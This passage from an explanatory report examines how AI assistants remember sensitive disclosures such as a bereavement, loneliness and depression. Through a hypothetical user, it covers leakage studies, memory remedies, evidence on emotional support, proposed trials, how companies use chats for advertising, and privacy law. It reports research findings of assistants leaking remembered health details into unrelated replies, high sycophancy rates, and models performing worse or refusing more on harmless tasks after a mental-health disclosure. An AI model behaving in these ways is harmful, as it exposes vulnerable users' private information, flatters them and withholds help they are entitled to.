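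| Remedy | How it works | Measured benefit | Measured cost | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering at storage | Software rewrites each summary to remove personal details before saving it | Inferable attributes fell from 58% to 51% | Fit with earlier conversations fell from 4.5 to 3.5 out of 5 | Kaneko and colleagues |
| Separate headings | The model sees every memory, grouped by area of life | Failures from irrelevant memories fell by 8.8 points on average | None; misses of helpful memories fell from 23.3% to 20.7% | Hannoon and colleagues |
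| Retrieval by similarity | The model sees only memories that resemble the request | Failures from irrelevant memories fell from 56.2% to 24.4% | Misses of helpful memories rose from 23.3% to 71.3% | Hannoon and colleagues |
| Selection by a second model | Another model picks the memories that the first one sees | Failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 31% | Misses of helpful memories rose from 19% to 27% | Pulipaka and colleagues |
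| Instruction at the time of reply | The model must not bring up listed attributes first | Inferable attributes fell from 58% to 53% | Fit with earlier conversations fell from 4.5 to 4.2 out of 5 | Kaneko and colleagues |

The rows from Kaneko and colleagues measure what a record reveals, while the other rows measure spoiled replies, so the two sets of percentages cannot be compared.

Mara's letter shows why retrieval by similarity can lose so many helpful memories. A request about a lease does not look much like a note that her husband died in March, so the software would probably leave out the one memory the letter needs. A second model could work out that a death matters to a joint tenancy, which may be why selection by a model loses fewer helpful memories, though it also lets more irrelevant ones through.

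Headings had no downside in this test, but they don't stop the model from reading the diagnosis under "health" while it writes to the landlord. They also work less well for memories that belong under more than one heading, such as the death. They barely changed the rate of sycophancy, which stayed at around 95%.

A strict separation would keep the health notes out of the model's context whenever Mara writes to someone else. *Authorization Before Context*, a 2026 proposal, would check the audience before a memory reaches the model. Keeping the notes out also prevents a kind of leak that no instruction can prevent. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) showed that when a remembered health condition is in the model's context, outsiders can sometimes infer it from ordinary replies that never mention it.

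But if the assistant never used family notes for housing tasks, it would also leave the death out of the letter. When the question comes up, the simplest solution is to let Mara decide which notes it can use. The assistant could ask whether anything has changed since she signed the lease.

None of these studies tested expiry dates for notes. The nearest evidence comes from Kaneko and colleagues, who repeated their experiment with a memory system that overwrites or deletes facts when newer conversations supersede them. Using memory still added about 10 points to what the record revealed, much the same as when the system kept everything. Unless Mara raised the subject again, though, that system would keep her remark that she speaks to nobody, whereas an expiry date would eventually remove it. The finding that irrelevant memories increase leaks gives some reason to expect that deleting old ones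 would help.

The wording of an instruction matters too. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several instructions on five models. Telling a model to ignore its memories unless they were strictly necessary made it safer but less useful. They got a better balance by telling it to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's opinions as fact. An automatic procedure had refined that instruction using failed replies.

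Under the instruction written by Kaneko and colleagues, the assistant should not mention the death in the letter unless Mara does, because marital status and housing are both on the instruction's list. If she wanted the death mentioned, she could add a sentence to the draft. She could also delete an unwanted mention of her depression, but only if she noticed it before the letter went out, and an assistant that sends email by itself might not give her the chance. It therefore makes sense to accept more omissions in return for fewer leaks when a message goes to someone else. The balance is different for the sleeping tablets, because nobody else sees the reply and an omission could be dangerous.

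It is uncertain how far these results apply to current assistants. The two benchmarks' published scores are mostly for models from 2025, and the leading models of December 2026 are newer than any in these studies. The old failure rates may no longer hold, but progress may not have solved the problem either. In PersistBench, larger models and models that reason before answering were not consistently better. Developers may soon provide more recent figures, since Fairoze and colleagues note that evaluations of leading models have begun to report how well the models use only the relevant context, and cite Meta as an example.

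### Three thousand letters to a landlord

A better test would use current assistants with their own memory systems, and disclosures like Mara's instead of census facts. Researchers could create many invented users who have told the assistant about a death, their isolation and a diagnosis. Half would have a lease shared with the person who died and half a lease in their own name only, with everything else the same. When writing to the landlord, a good assistant would mention the death for the first group but not the second, and leave out the diagnosis for both. People who have been bereaved or depressed should decide what counts as a leak, including hints, because they know what they would mind a landlord reading.

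The researchers would run each request under three conditions: with the disclosures excluded from memory, with them stored alongside a rule for their use, and with them stored behind software that controls when the model sees them. They should also repeat the conversations over several simulated months to find out whether the assistant gradually draws out more disclosures.

Such a test has to be large, because a few letters that omit the diagnosis prove little. If the diagnosis appeared in none of 3,000 letters, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. Even at that rate, someone who sent a hundred such letters would have almost a 10% chance of at least one leak. That risk may be too high for a diagnosis, and companies and users would have to decide whether to accept it.

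If an assistant met the agreed standard with only the use rule, and still mentioned the death when the lease required it, the risk of the model making mistakes would be a much weaker reason to exclude Mara's disclosures. If it passed only when software controlled access, the company should not leave the decision to the model. If it failed even with that software, Mara would be better off typing one sentence about her husband when she needed to than trusting the assistant not to bring up the rest.

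## Does remembering improve help for people in distress?

Even if an assistant kept Mara's diagnosis out of every letter, it would still need a good reason to store it. The usual reason is that memory leads to better support. To justify the risk, an assistant with memory has to help people noticeably more than one without it, and also do better than one that simply asks a question or two when the answer matters. OpenAI's tests of its safety summaries don't show whether memory helps this much, because they did not separate the effect of memory from that of new training.

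### Advice after a crisis

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed study of how an assistant with memory supports people over time. The researchers condensed chat histories donated by 22 people, each covering at least six months, into series of everyday concerns. They used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to act out each series over 60 conversations with Google's Gemma 4, which had a memory system modelled on those of commercial chatbots. Varying the users' tone and health knowledge produced 1,584 simulated users.

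Each of them went through nine runs, one for every combination of three crises (suicidal thoughts, self-harm or acute anxiety) and three conditions, for a total of 14,256 runs. The control condition had no crisis. In the baseline condition, the user disclosed a crisis at session 30 and never mentioned it again. In the callback condition, the user brought it up again one to three times. A script set whether the user was recovering, stuck, torn between progress and hopelessness, or claiming to be fine while still showing distress.

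The researchers worked with three clinicians to develop CARE (Context-Aware and Readiness-Evaluative), a framework for judging the replies. It divides recovery into four states, from acute crisis to rebuilding a routine. It also divides advice into help with getting through the moment, arranging continuing support, and making long-term changes. Advice is premature if the user isn't ready for it, as when the assistant suggests a course of therapy to someone in the middle of a panic attack. It lags if the assistant offers breathing exercises to someone who is ready to look for a therapist. CARE also records omissions, meaning support that the clinicians expected but the assistant didn't give.

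In the baseline condition, 20.8% of the assistant's advice was premature. The share fell to 14.9% when users returned to the crisis. Lagging advice also became less common, but those changes were not statistically significant.

| Crisis | Lagging advice, crisis not mentioned again | Lagging advice, user returned to it | Sessions with omissions, crisis not mentioned again | Sessions with omissions, user returned to it |
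|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 25.9% | 20.5% | 59.3% | 30.8% |
| Self-harm | 19.0% | 16.7% | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| Anxiety | 41.6% | 25.8% | 82.7% | 66.8% |

The lagging rates count only advice to users who were ready for next steps. The assistant wrote something the clinicians considered counterproductive in 1.8% of sessions and something they recommended in 68.9%. Its most common failures were not following up and not suggesting or working out a plan for what to do next.

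Min and colleagues also found that premature advice was about three times as common in replies after a crisis as in calm stretches of the same simulated conversations (7.4% against 2.3%). It was most common when the user was stuck (18.4%, compared with 10.1% for users who were recovering). People who are stuck may be the least able to act on a list of next steps.

The assistant had a memory in both crisis conditions, but it did better when the user raised the crisis again. A stored record may be a poor substitute for hearing how someone is now. However, in half of the scripts where the user raised the crisis again, the user was recovering and asking for a next step, which may also have made the assistant's task easier.

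The study can't show whether memory helped, because Min and colleagues didn't test the assistant without it. Much of the advice may have owed little to memory. In a small check with one invented user and a different model, 52 of 56 recommendations neither followed from anything in memory nor contradicted it. The main results also come from simulated users and a single assistant model. Another model labelled the replies, and human annotators agreed with its labels for types of advice only about 71% of the time. None of the crises was a bereavement. The omission score is also a problem for Mara's case, because it treats follow-up as something the assistant owes the user, though the researchers acknowledge that a check-in can be an unwanted reminder.

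### What background information adds

An earlier disclosure can explain a later one, and individual examples are easy to find. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long-term emotional support, includes an example in which a person feels overwhelmed by a sister's engagement. The reaction makes sense only to someone who remembers the person's own breakup months before.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, used a benchmark called PENGUIN to measure how much such background helps. Its 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half invented, each pair a sensitive question with facts about the person asking. One person asks whether it is selfish to sometimes want everything to stop. The question could be a joke about work, or it could come from a 19-year-old considering suicide. Six models answered with and without the background, and GPT-4o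 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for alertness to risk, empathy and fit with the person's situation. The background raised the average score from 2.79 to 4.00.

The researchers also supplied one fact at a time. With no facts, the score in this test was 3.12. Information about the person's mental health raised it to 3.97, more than any other fact, and their current emotion raised it to 3.90. Marital status, which could be "widowed", was the most useful demographic fact and raised it to 3.67. On this evidence, two of Mara's disclosures are among the most useful facts an assistant could have.

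Part of the gain came from the scoring method. GPT-4o, which rated the answers, saw the person's background even when the answering model had not, and one of its three ratings rewarded answers that fitted that background. Its scores did closely match those of human raters on a sample of 350 cases. A bigger limitation is that the models received only current facts, supplied with the question, so PENGUIN measures the value of knowing something about a person today rather than the value of having stored it earlier.

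An assistant can get much of that benefit by asking the user questions. Wu and colleagues built a system that decides what to ask before it answers. With an average of 2.7 questions, it raised scores from 2.86 to 3.77, about three-quarters of the gain from having the full background. Wu and colleagues assumed that people answer truthfully. A person who is planning to harm herself may not, and a record of what she said last week could help most in that case. The case for storing such information is much weaker for everyday advice to someone willing to answer.

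### When a profile gets in the way

Background information about a user can also make a model worse at understanding feelings. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how someone will probably feel about an unexpected promotion. The correct answer, joy, doesn't depend on who is asking. They then added a profile of the user, either someone with money and connections or someone facing economic and social barriers.

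The profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 models, and 10 of these did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with an advantaged user's profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged user's, so most of its loss came from having a profile at all. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9%, 81.6% and 76.6%, so the gap between the two users was larger than the drop from adding the advantaged user's profile.

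Fang and colleagues also found that advice differed between social groups. Claude 3.7 chose worse responses to emotional problems for women and non-binary people than for men, while a small Qwen model did better for them. Opposite biases are hard to fix with one general instruction. But training two small models to recognise when a profile was irrelevant shrank the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users, so the problem is not inevitable. These models are also old by now.

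The two benchmarks conflict less than their headline results suggest, because the facts in PENGUIN bore on the question, whereas Fang and colleagues removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the user. Knowing that Mara is a widow should improve a reply about her own low mood but may distort a reply about a colleague's. Facts that seem relevant can also mislead a model. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how harmless personal details can lead a model to treat a dangerous request as legitimate.

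### How grief, loneliness and depression go out of date

A death is permanent, but for most people grief becomes less intense with time. The diagnostic manual used by US psychiatrists does not allow a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder in an adult until a year after the death. Grief can also return sharply on a birthday or an anniversary. A single expiry date for the whole note would therefore be a mistake. If the assistant forgot the death after six months, it might ask what Mara's husband wants for Christmas. If it kept everything, it might still be offering condolences in three years. It could keep the fact and date of the death, with her permission, and let any description of how she is coping expire within weeks.

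Most evidence about unwanted reminders of a death comes from individual cases. After Facebook showed Eric Meyer pictures of his late daughter in 2014, he suggested that the company ask people whether they wanted a preview before showing them one. The following year, Facebook let users exclude people and dates from its "On This Day" memories. That helps, but a bereaved person has to find the setting and enter the name of the person who died. Users can also avoid a photo feature more easily than they can avoid an assistant, which might mention the death while helping with a tax form. No study appears to have measured how often assistants do this or how much it hurts.

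Loneliness can change much faster, and an outdated note that Mara speaks to nobody might lead the assistant to stop suggesting that she ring a friend. The philosopher Lucy Osler has warned that personalised chatbots can confirm the stories people tell about themselves. "They can box you in," she told the Wall Street Journal, as Dupré reports in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*. A note like this should expire after a few weeks unless Mara renews it.

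An accurate memory of a user's loneliness may carry a different risk, by making the assistant such good company that the user spends less time with other people. Several studies report that people feel less lonely after using chatbots for some weeks. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed Character.AI users for about a year, found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned, and the study did not isolate the effect of memory. Some people may also have turned to the app because their social lives were already shrinking.

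Many people who recover from depression have another episode. The diagnosis can stay relevant to a new prescription long after someone's mood has lifted, but notes on severity and medicines go out of date quickly. If Mara has changed antidepressants since June, an assistant that relies on its old note instead of asking what she takes now could miss a dangerous interaction.

Remembering a user's diagnosis may also make an assistant less useful for unrelated tasks. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models a short self-description before each task and sometimes added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." On harmless tasks, the added sentence lowered GPT-5.2's average score from 55.7% to 51.9% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 50.7% to 44.6%. The self-description alone, which mentioned only a job and hobbies, had already lowered their scores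 by 6.6 and 8.8 points. The effects of the disclosure were modest, and not all remained significant after statistical correction. The tasks were also adapted from a misuse benchmark, which may have made the models unusually cautious.

### What people say about being remembered

People who use companion apps often value memory because it makes conversations feel continuous. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight users about times when a companion had remembered or forgotten something. One liked it when the companion asked, "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" The companion returned to a shared activity without mentioning that it had remembered it.

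Two days after feeling low, the same person was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" Another person described a companion that kept returning to the details of a painful experience even when they tried to change the subject. General assistants do this too. Dupré describes a man who mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning a summer trip. He told the Wall Street Journal that for months afterwards it steered unrelated conversations back to his marriage.

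Feeling remembered can also lead people to disclose more than they meant to, as some users of AI companions reported in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026). They said that continuity made them feel "seen" or "heard". One worried about losing the conversations, which suggests that deleting memories by default could also hurt some people.

These reports are good evidence of what people enjoy and resent, but people can feel understood without getting better. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two stress-support chatbots over four weeks with 60 adults. Both chatbots remembered past conversations, and one also remembered sleep, heart rate and activity data from a smart ring. Users of the chatbot with the ring data praised the personalisation about three times as often (44.4% against 14.3%). Their stress fell by 14.2%, compared with 3.6% in the other group,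 but the difference was not statistically significant. With 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large effect. The researchers did not assign people at random, and they excluded anyone with a mental health diagnosis.

### Whether to mention the anniversary

Decisions about the anniversary are hardest in March, when Mara may write about something else or not write at all. Guo and colleagues propose that an AI companion check five things before using a memory: whether it is still valid, whether the user has set a boundary, whether it adds anything, whether the present moment justifies using it, and how far to use it. The companion then ignores the memory, uses it to shape the reply without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks first.

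| What Mara writes near the anniversary | What the assistant could do with the date |
|---|---|
| She wants a soup recipe | Ignore it and give her the recipe |
| She wants to book a dentist that week | Suggest other days without saying why |
| She can't settle to anything and doesn't know why | Mention that the anniversary is on Thursday and ask if that could be part of it |
| She wants to plan a weekend away with her choir | Ask whether she wants to keep any days free |

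Two AI judges preferred replies written with this procedure, by margins of 15 and 23 percentage points across five models. The advantage was not clear for the GPT and Claude models taken separately, and no users rated the replies.

If Mara writes nothing, the assistant has to decide whether to send a message at all. Suppose there is a probability *p* that she would welcome it, that a welcome message does her an amount of good *b*, and that an unwelcome one does an amount of harm *h*. Sending it is worthwhile on average only if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, or

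*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*).

If an unwelcome reminder hurts three times as much as a welcome one helps, the assistant needs to be more than 75% sure that a reminder will be welcome. A note that her husband died in March can't provide that confidence. Her agreement in September might, though she could have changed her mind since. The message could therefore leave the death out: "You asked me to check in this week. Would you like to look at your plan?" Anyone who saw that on her phone would learn nothing about her husband, and she could ignore it.

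If she replies that she can't face it, the assistant should drop the plan and offer to talk about something else. Listing bereavement groups at that point would resemble the premature advice that stuck users received in the simulations.

### A trial that includes an anniversary

Researchers could cheaply answer part of the question by repeating Min and colleagues' simulation with memory switched off. That would show whether memory improves the timing of advice, but only a trial with real people could show whether it makes them feel better.

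Such a trial should recruit recently bereaved people, lonely people and people with depression as separate groups, because memory might help one group and harm another. Within each group, researchers would randomly assign participants to one of three assistants. The first would start every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. The second would also have no memory but could ask up to three questions when the answer mattered. The third would remember the disclosures the participant had approved. All three would use the same model and the same crisis safeguards. The trial would last at least 13 months to include the first anniversary of each death.

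The main outcomes should be standard measures of grief, loneliness and depression, along with time spent with other people and the number of unwanted reminders. Researchers should take the first measurements before participants learn which assistant they will have, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did with loneliness. Participants will soon notice whether their assistant remembers them, so interviewers who don't know the assignments should assess their symptoms.

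The trial would need about 390 people per assistant in each group to finish, or about 3,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (0.2 standard deviations) between two assistants. If only 37% stayed to the end, as in the year-long study of Character.AI users, researchers would have to recruit about 9,500.

The most important comparison is between an assistant that remembers and one that asks. If people with depression did better with the one that remembered, but lonely people did equally well with either, a company would have a reason to offer to store Mara's diagnosis but no reason to keep her remark that she speaks to nobody.

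## What binds the company that holds the record?

If a trial like that showed that the assistant that remembers worked better, Mara might reasonably agree to let it store her diagnosis. She would be relying on the company's promise to use the note only to help her. That promise would be harder to keep if the company needed more revenue, a court demanded its records or somebody bought the business.

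Revenue pressure is the easiest to examine, because OpenAI and Meta have both published rules on how conversations with an assistant may influence advertising.

### OpenAI's rules for ads

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. OpenAI then faced a projected loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. In January of that year it announced ads for the free version of ChatGPT and for its Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI set out principles for the ads, including putting users' trust ahead of revenue and never selling their data to advertisers.

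The ads appear below ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI says they run on separate systems from the model and do not influence its answers. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, and cannot see chats or memories. If OpenAI keeps to this, advertisers cannot pay to influence the assistant's advice. But OpenAI could still use what it knows about Mara to choose which ad she sees.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bars ads from conversations that show a real person's emotional vulnerability, and the version of 20 November names grief and loneliness as examples. It also bars them from conversations about significant mental distress or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. This list is broader than the one Claude's memory filter uses. It covers all three of Mara's disclosures, so her messages in March, May and June should have been free of ads.

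OpenAI has revised the policy seven times since publishing it in March 2026. In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, while keeping the exclusion for sensitive ones. A user who relied on the March version would therefore have been out of date within weeks. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported in August that OpenAI had not corrected its launch announcement, which still said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics". It also reported a test by SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking tools, in which 28.69% of commercial prompts about healthcare returned an ad. That does not show that the safeguard failed, since a question about buying health insurance is very different from a message about a diagnosis. Not all the revisions have favoured advertisers, and OpenAI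 describes the November version as a clarification of existing rules.

### A death in March and an ad in September

Suppose Mara uses the free plan in the United States, with memory and personalised ads switched on. In March she writes about her husband's death, and ChatGPT shows no ad but saves a memory that he has died. In September she asks for ideas for a week by the sea. This conversation isn't about grief, so an ad can appear. Could the system choose an ad for a singles' cruise because of that memory?

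OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, allows this in general terms. When a user has switched on both personalisation and memory, the system can use saved memories and recent conversations to choose an ad. The same page says that ads are not eligible to appear near sensitive topics, including mental health. This limits where an ad appears, but not which memories the system may consult when it chooses an ad for a different conversation. The ad policies do not mention memory or past chats.

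The only direct answer comes from an interview on the OpenAI Podcast, *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), released the day the test began. Asad Awan, who leads the company's work on ads, said that users can control which past chats inform their ads. "Of course, sensitive chats, those are never used," Awan added, and later said that the company filters such data out even when matching ads to users. If that is still the practice, what Mara wrote in March should not affect the ad in September. But neither the ad policies nor the help page repeats the commitment, so OpenAI could drop it without changing either.

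Even if OpenAI keeps it, the same fact could reach the ad system another way. In April, Mara might have asked how to take her late husband's name off an energy bill. Under the ad policies, "A passing reference alone does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible", so ChatGPT could treat this as an ordinary chat about a bill. If it saved a memory from that chat, a filter that removed only sensitive chats would let the memory through. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to exclude any mention of the death, whichever chat it came from.

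The filter also has to recognise sensitive chats. Awan praised its "high precision", which technically means that most of the chats it flags really are sensitive. Its recall, the share of sensitive chats it catches, matters more to Mara. A filter that flagged only the most obvious tenth of sensitive chats could have perfect precision. Awan may have been using "precision" loosely, and OpenAI has not published either figure.

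OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) does not clearly rule out choosing ads based on sensitive facts that users have stated. The 18 May version lets the company personalise ads for free and Go users, subject to their settings, and says that OpenAI does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. But choosing an ad from a stated fact requires no inference, and WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* notes that OpenAI doesn't explain which data it considers sensitive. WIRED also found that the assurance about sensitive data had briefly disappeared from an updated version of the policy. OpenAI called this an error and restored a similar sentence after the reporter asked about it.

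OpenAI's health notice has the same kind of gap. Its promise not to target ads covers only synced medical records, and it is unclear whether that includes a memory that ChatGPT makes while discussing them. The notice's passage on training refers separately to conversations about the records and "content derived from it", which suggests that OpenAI distinguishes the records from what ChatGPT writes about them.

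Mara can avoid most of this uncertainty by turning off personalised ads, or only their use of past chats and memory. With personalisation off, ads depend on the current conversation. With the narrower option, her memories might still affect ads indirectly, because OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" in the current chat among the things that can inform a personalised ad. If ChatGPT uses its memory that she is a widow to suggest quiet hotels for one, that reply might influence the ad below it, even though the ad system did not access her memories.

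The rules are stricter in Europe. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers the UK, OpenAI uses past chats to personalise ads only if the user consents. Otherwise it can show generic ads based on things like the current chat, location and time of day. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a similar arrangement, in which ads do not currently draw on memories from earlier chats. So if Mara lived in Britain and had declined personalised ads, her bereavement should not influence the ad in September.

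An advertiser may also know about her loss without using ChatGPT's memory. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises tests in which the news site 404 Media bought its own ads. Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI checks against its users. A large chain of funeral directors could upload its recent customers' email addresses. OpenAI told 404 Media that advertisers need at least 25,000 matched users to target a list, and that they can't see who matched. These limits make it hard to single out one widow, but a company could still advertise to a large group of widows.

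### Meta's exclusion by topic

Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to personalise ads and other content on 16 December 2025. For example, Meta said, someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. MacRumors' *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025) reported that users could opt out only by not using the assistant. They could limit ads on particular topics or block advertisers one at a time. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

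Meta says it does not use certain topics to target ads, including health, political views and sexual orientation. This rule is in one respect better than OpenAI's written one, because it restricts how the information is used and not just where the ad appears. Under Meta's rule, Mara's depression should not be used to target her ads in September any more than in June. But the list MacRumors gives does not mention grief or loneliness, so the rule may not cover them. OpenAI's policy names both but leaves open what happens to that information later.

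Meta is also under more commercial pressure than OpenAI to use memory for ads. Nusca (2025), in *Meta to use users’ AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*, put advertising at 98% of Meta's projected revenue of $196 billion. OpenAI sells subscriptions as well as ads, so it could stop using memory for ads and still have a business.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, and 35 other organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, to suspend Meta's plan to use chatbot conversations for ads before it started. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) argues that conversations reveal more than ordinary browsing, including mental health concerns, and that companies should need opt-in consent to use them for ads. Its legal case relies on a 2020 order that requires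 Meta to assess the privacy risks of each new use of consumer data and forbids it to misrepresent how private that data is, and on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

Deception is harder to prove than unfairness, because Meta announced the change in October and said it would notify users. EPIC replies that most people don't read corporate blogs and that the email to users was too vague. A practice is unfair only if it causes a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. Meta could argue that anyone can avoid the injury by not talking to the assistant. That argument would be weak for someone like Mara, who may have confided in the assistant months before she thought about ads, although Meta did exclude conversations from before the change took effect.

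### Two services that people confided in

The FTC had already acted against a company that used people's disclosures of distress for advertising. In March 2023 it accused BetterHelp, the online therapy company, of promising to keep users' email addresses and answers to health questions private, then sharing them with Facebook, Snapchat and other firms. BetterHelp had given Facebook the addresses of people who had been in therapy so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's ads. The addresses contained no health information, but because they came from a therapy service, each one revealed that its owner had sought help.

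BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's final order, issued that July, banned it from sharing health data for advertising and required it to pay $7.8 million, which the FTC divided among about 800,000 customers, less than $10 each. The FTC could act because BetterHelp had broken specific promises, and a vaguer policy would have made the case harder to bring.

Crisis Text Line, a US charity that supports people in crisis by text message, is a less clear-cut example because it removed identifying details from the data it shared and disclosed the sharing in its terms. In January 2022 Politico reported that the charity had shared data from its conversations with people in distress. The data went to Loris, a customer-service software company that the charity had set up and partly owned. Loris used what the charity had learned from those conversations to help businesses deal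 with their customers.

Crisis Text Line argued that the arrangement was ethical and would help to fund its work. Critics doubted that a person who is thinking about suicide can meaningfully agree to a long set of terms. Within days of the article, the charity stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete the data it had. Public anger worked much faster than the FTC did, but only after a journalist found out about the arrangement. Needing money for a good cause and believing that anonymised data could do no harm were enough to lead the charity to put the conversations to another use, even without a hunger for profit.

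### Courts and new owners

A court can override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have erased. The publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order covered consumer accounts, including deleted and temporary chats, but exempted business customers on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and a district judge upheld the order in June.

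OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to lift it. It still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, along with some from accounts the publishers identified. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. A person who told ChatGPT about a diagnosis in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening had done everything the product allowed to erase it, but OpenAI kept the conversation because of a lawsuit that didn't involve her.

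Altman responded to the dispute by proposing a legal privilege for conversations with AI, similar to the one that protects what people tell a therapist. The argument for it is that people will not speak freely if a court can later read what they wrote. Many users already confide in assistants, and exposure harms them just as much as if they had confided in a licensed therapist.

Opponents can point out that a therapist's privilege comes with professional duties that an assistant does not have. A privilege could also hide evidence about the company's own conduct. If a user died after months of conversations with a chatbot, the chat log might be the only record of what the chatbot wrote. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving the privilege, and the right to waive it, to users and their families but not to the company. Even then, the privilege would restrict only what courts can demand,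 so OpenAI could still use a privileged conversation to choose an ad.

In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy terms allowed the company to disclose what users wrote.

A change of ownership is a less obvious risk. OpenAI's privacy policies in the United States and Europe both allow it to transfer personal data to a successor in a sale or bankruptcy. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among its most valuable assets. The customers had no vote on who bought the business, but they were fortunate that the buyer, a non-profit led by the company's co-founder, promised to keep the existing privacy policies.

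### What European law forbids

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018. Under Article 5, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and not process it later in ways incompatible with them. It must also limit the data to what those purposes require and keep it no longer than necessary. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, including health data, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

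Mara's diagnosis clearly falls under Article 9. Her bereavement and her remark that she speaks to nobody probably do not, unless a company uses them to draw conclusions about her mental health. They are still personal data, so Article 5 applies, but it protects them less than it appears to because the company writes the list of purposes. OpenAI tells European users in advance that it may use past chats to personalise ads if they agree, which makes it harder to argue later that this use was incompatible with the original purposes.

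Article 9 does affect OpenAI's generic ads in Europe, which use the context of the current chat. OpenAI justifies these ads by its legitimate interests, but Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. If the system chose an ad because of what Mara wrote about her depression, OpenAI would probably need her explicit consent. A failure of the filter that keeps ads away from health conversations could therefore break European law as well as the company's own policy. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

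The EU's AI Act appears to address this leverage. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies when the objective or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so the company need not have intended the distortion.

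Neither grief nor loneliness fits this wording well. In guidelines published that same month, the European Commission said that situations anyone may experience, such as loneliness, are not socially or economically specific enough to count. Long-term mental impairments can count as a disability, so lasting depression might qualify where a recent diagnosis would not. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may read the wording more broadly. The Commission also noted that exploiting loneliness could fall under the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a). That ban also requires significant harm, and persuading Mara to renew a £120 subscription would probably not be serious enough.

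An older law, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, comes closer. It bans aggressive selling, and in deciding whether a practice is aggressive, courts must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement is an obvious example. The consumer need not have a disability or suffer significant harm, but the seller must have pressured her enough to limit her freedom of choice. If an assistant had recorded a death in its long-term memory, the company would find it hard to deny knowing about it, although it might argue that no employee did.

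### What US law forbids

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and HIPAA does not normally cover consumer assistants. Most protection comes from the FTC and the states.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers health information that HIPAA leaves out. A company needs a person's consent to collect or share their health data beyond what is necessary for the service they asked for. The law counts inferring and processing as forms of collection, so it also limits use. It defines health data to include mental health conditions and conclusions about health that a company draws from other information. That covers Mara's diagnosis and a diagnosis guessed from her question about sleeping tablets, but probably not widowhood alone.

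People in Washington can sue under the state's consumer protection law, but they have to show an injury to their business or property. If an ad exploited Mara's depression and she bought something, the money she spent might count as such an injury, but her distress at seeing the ad would not.

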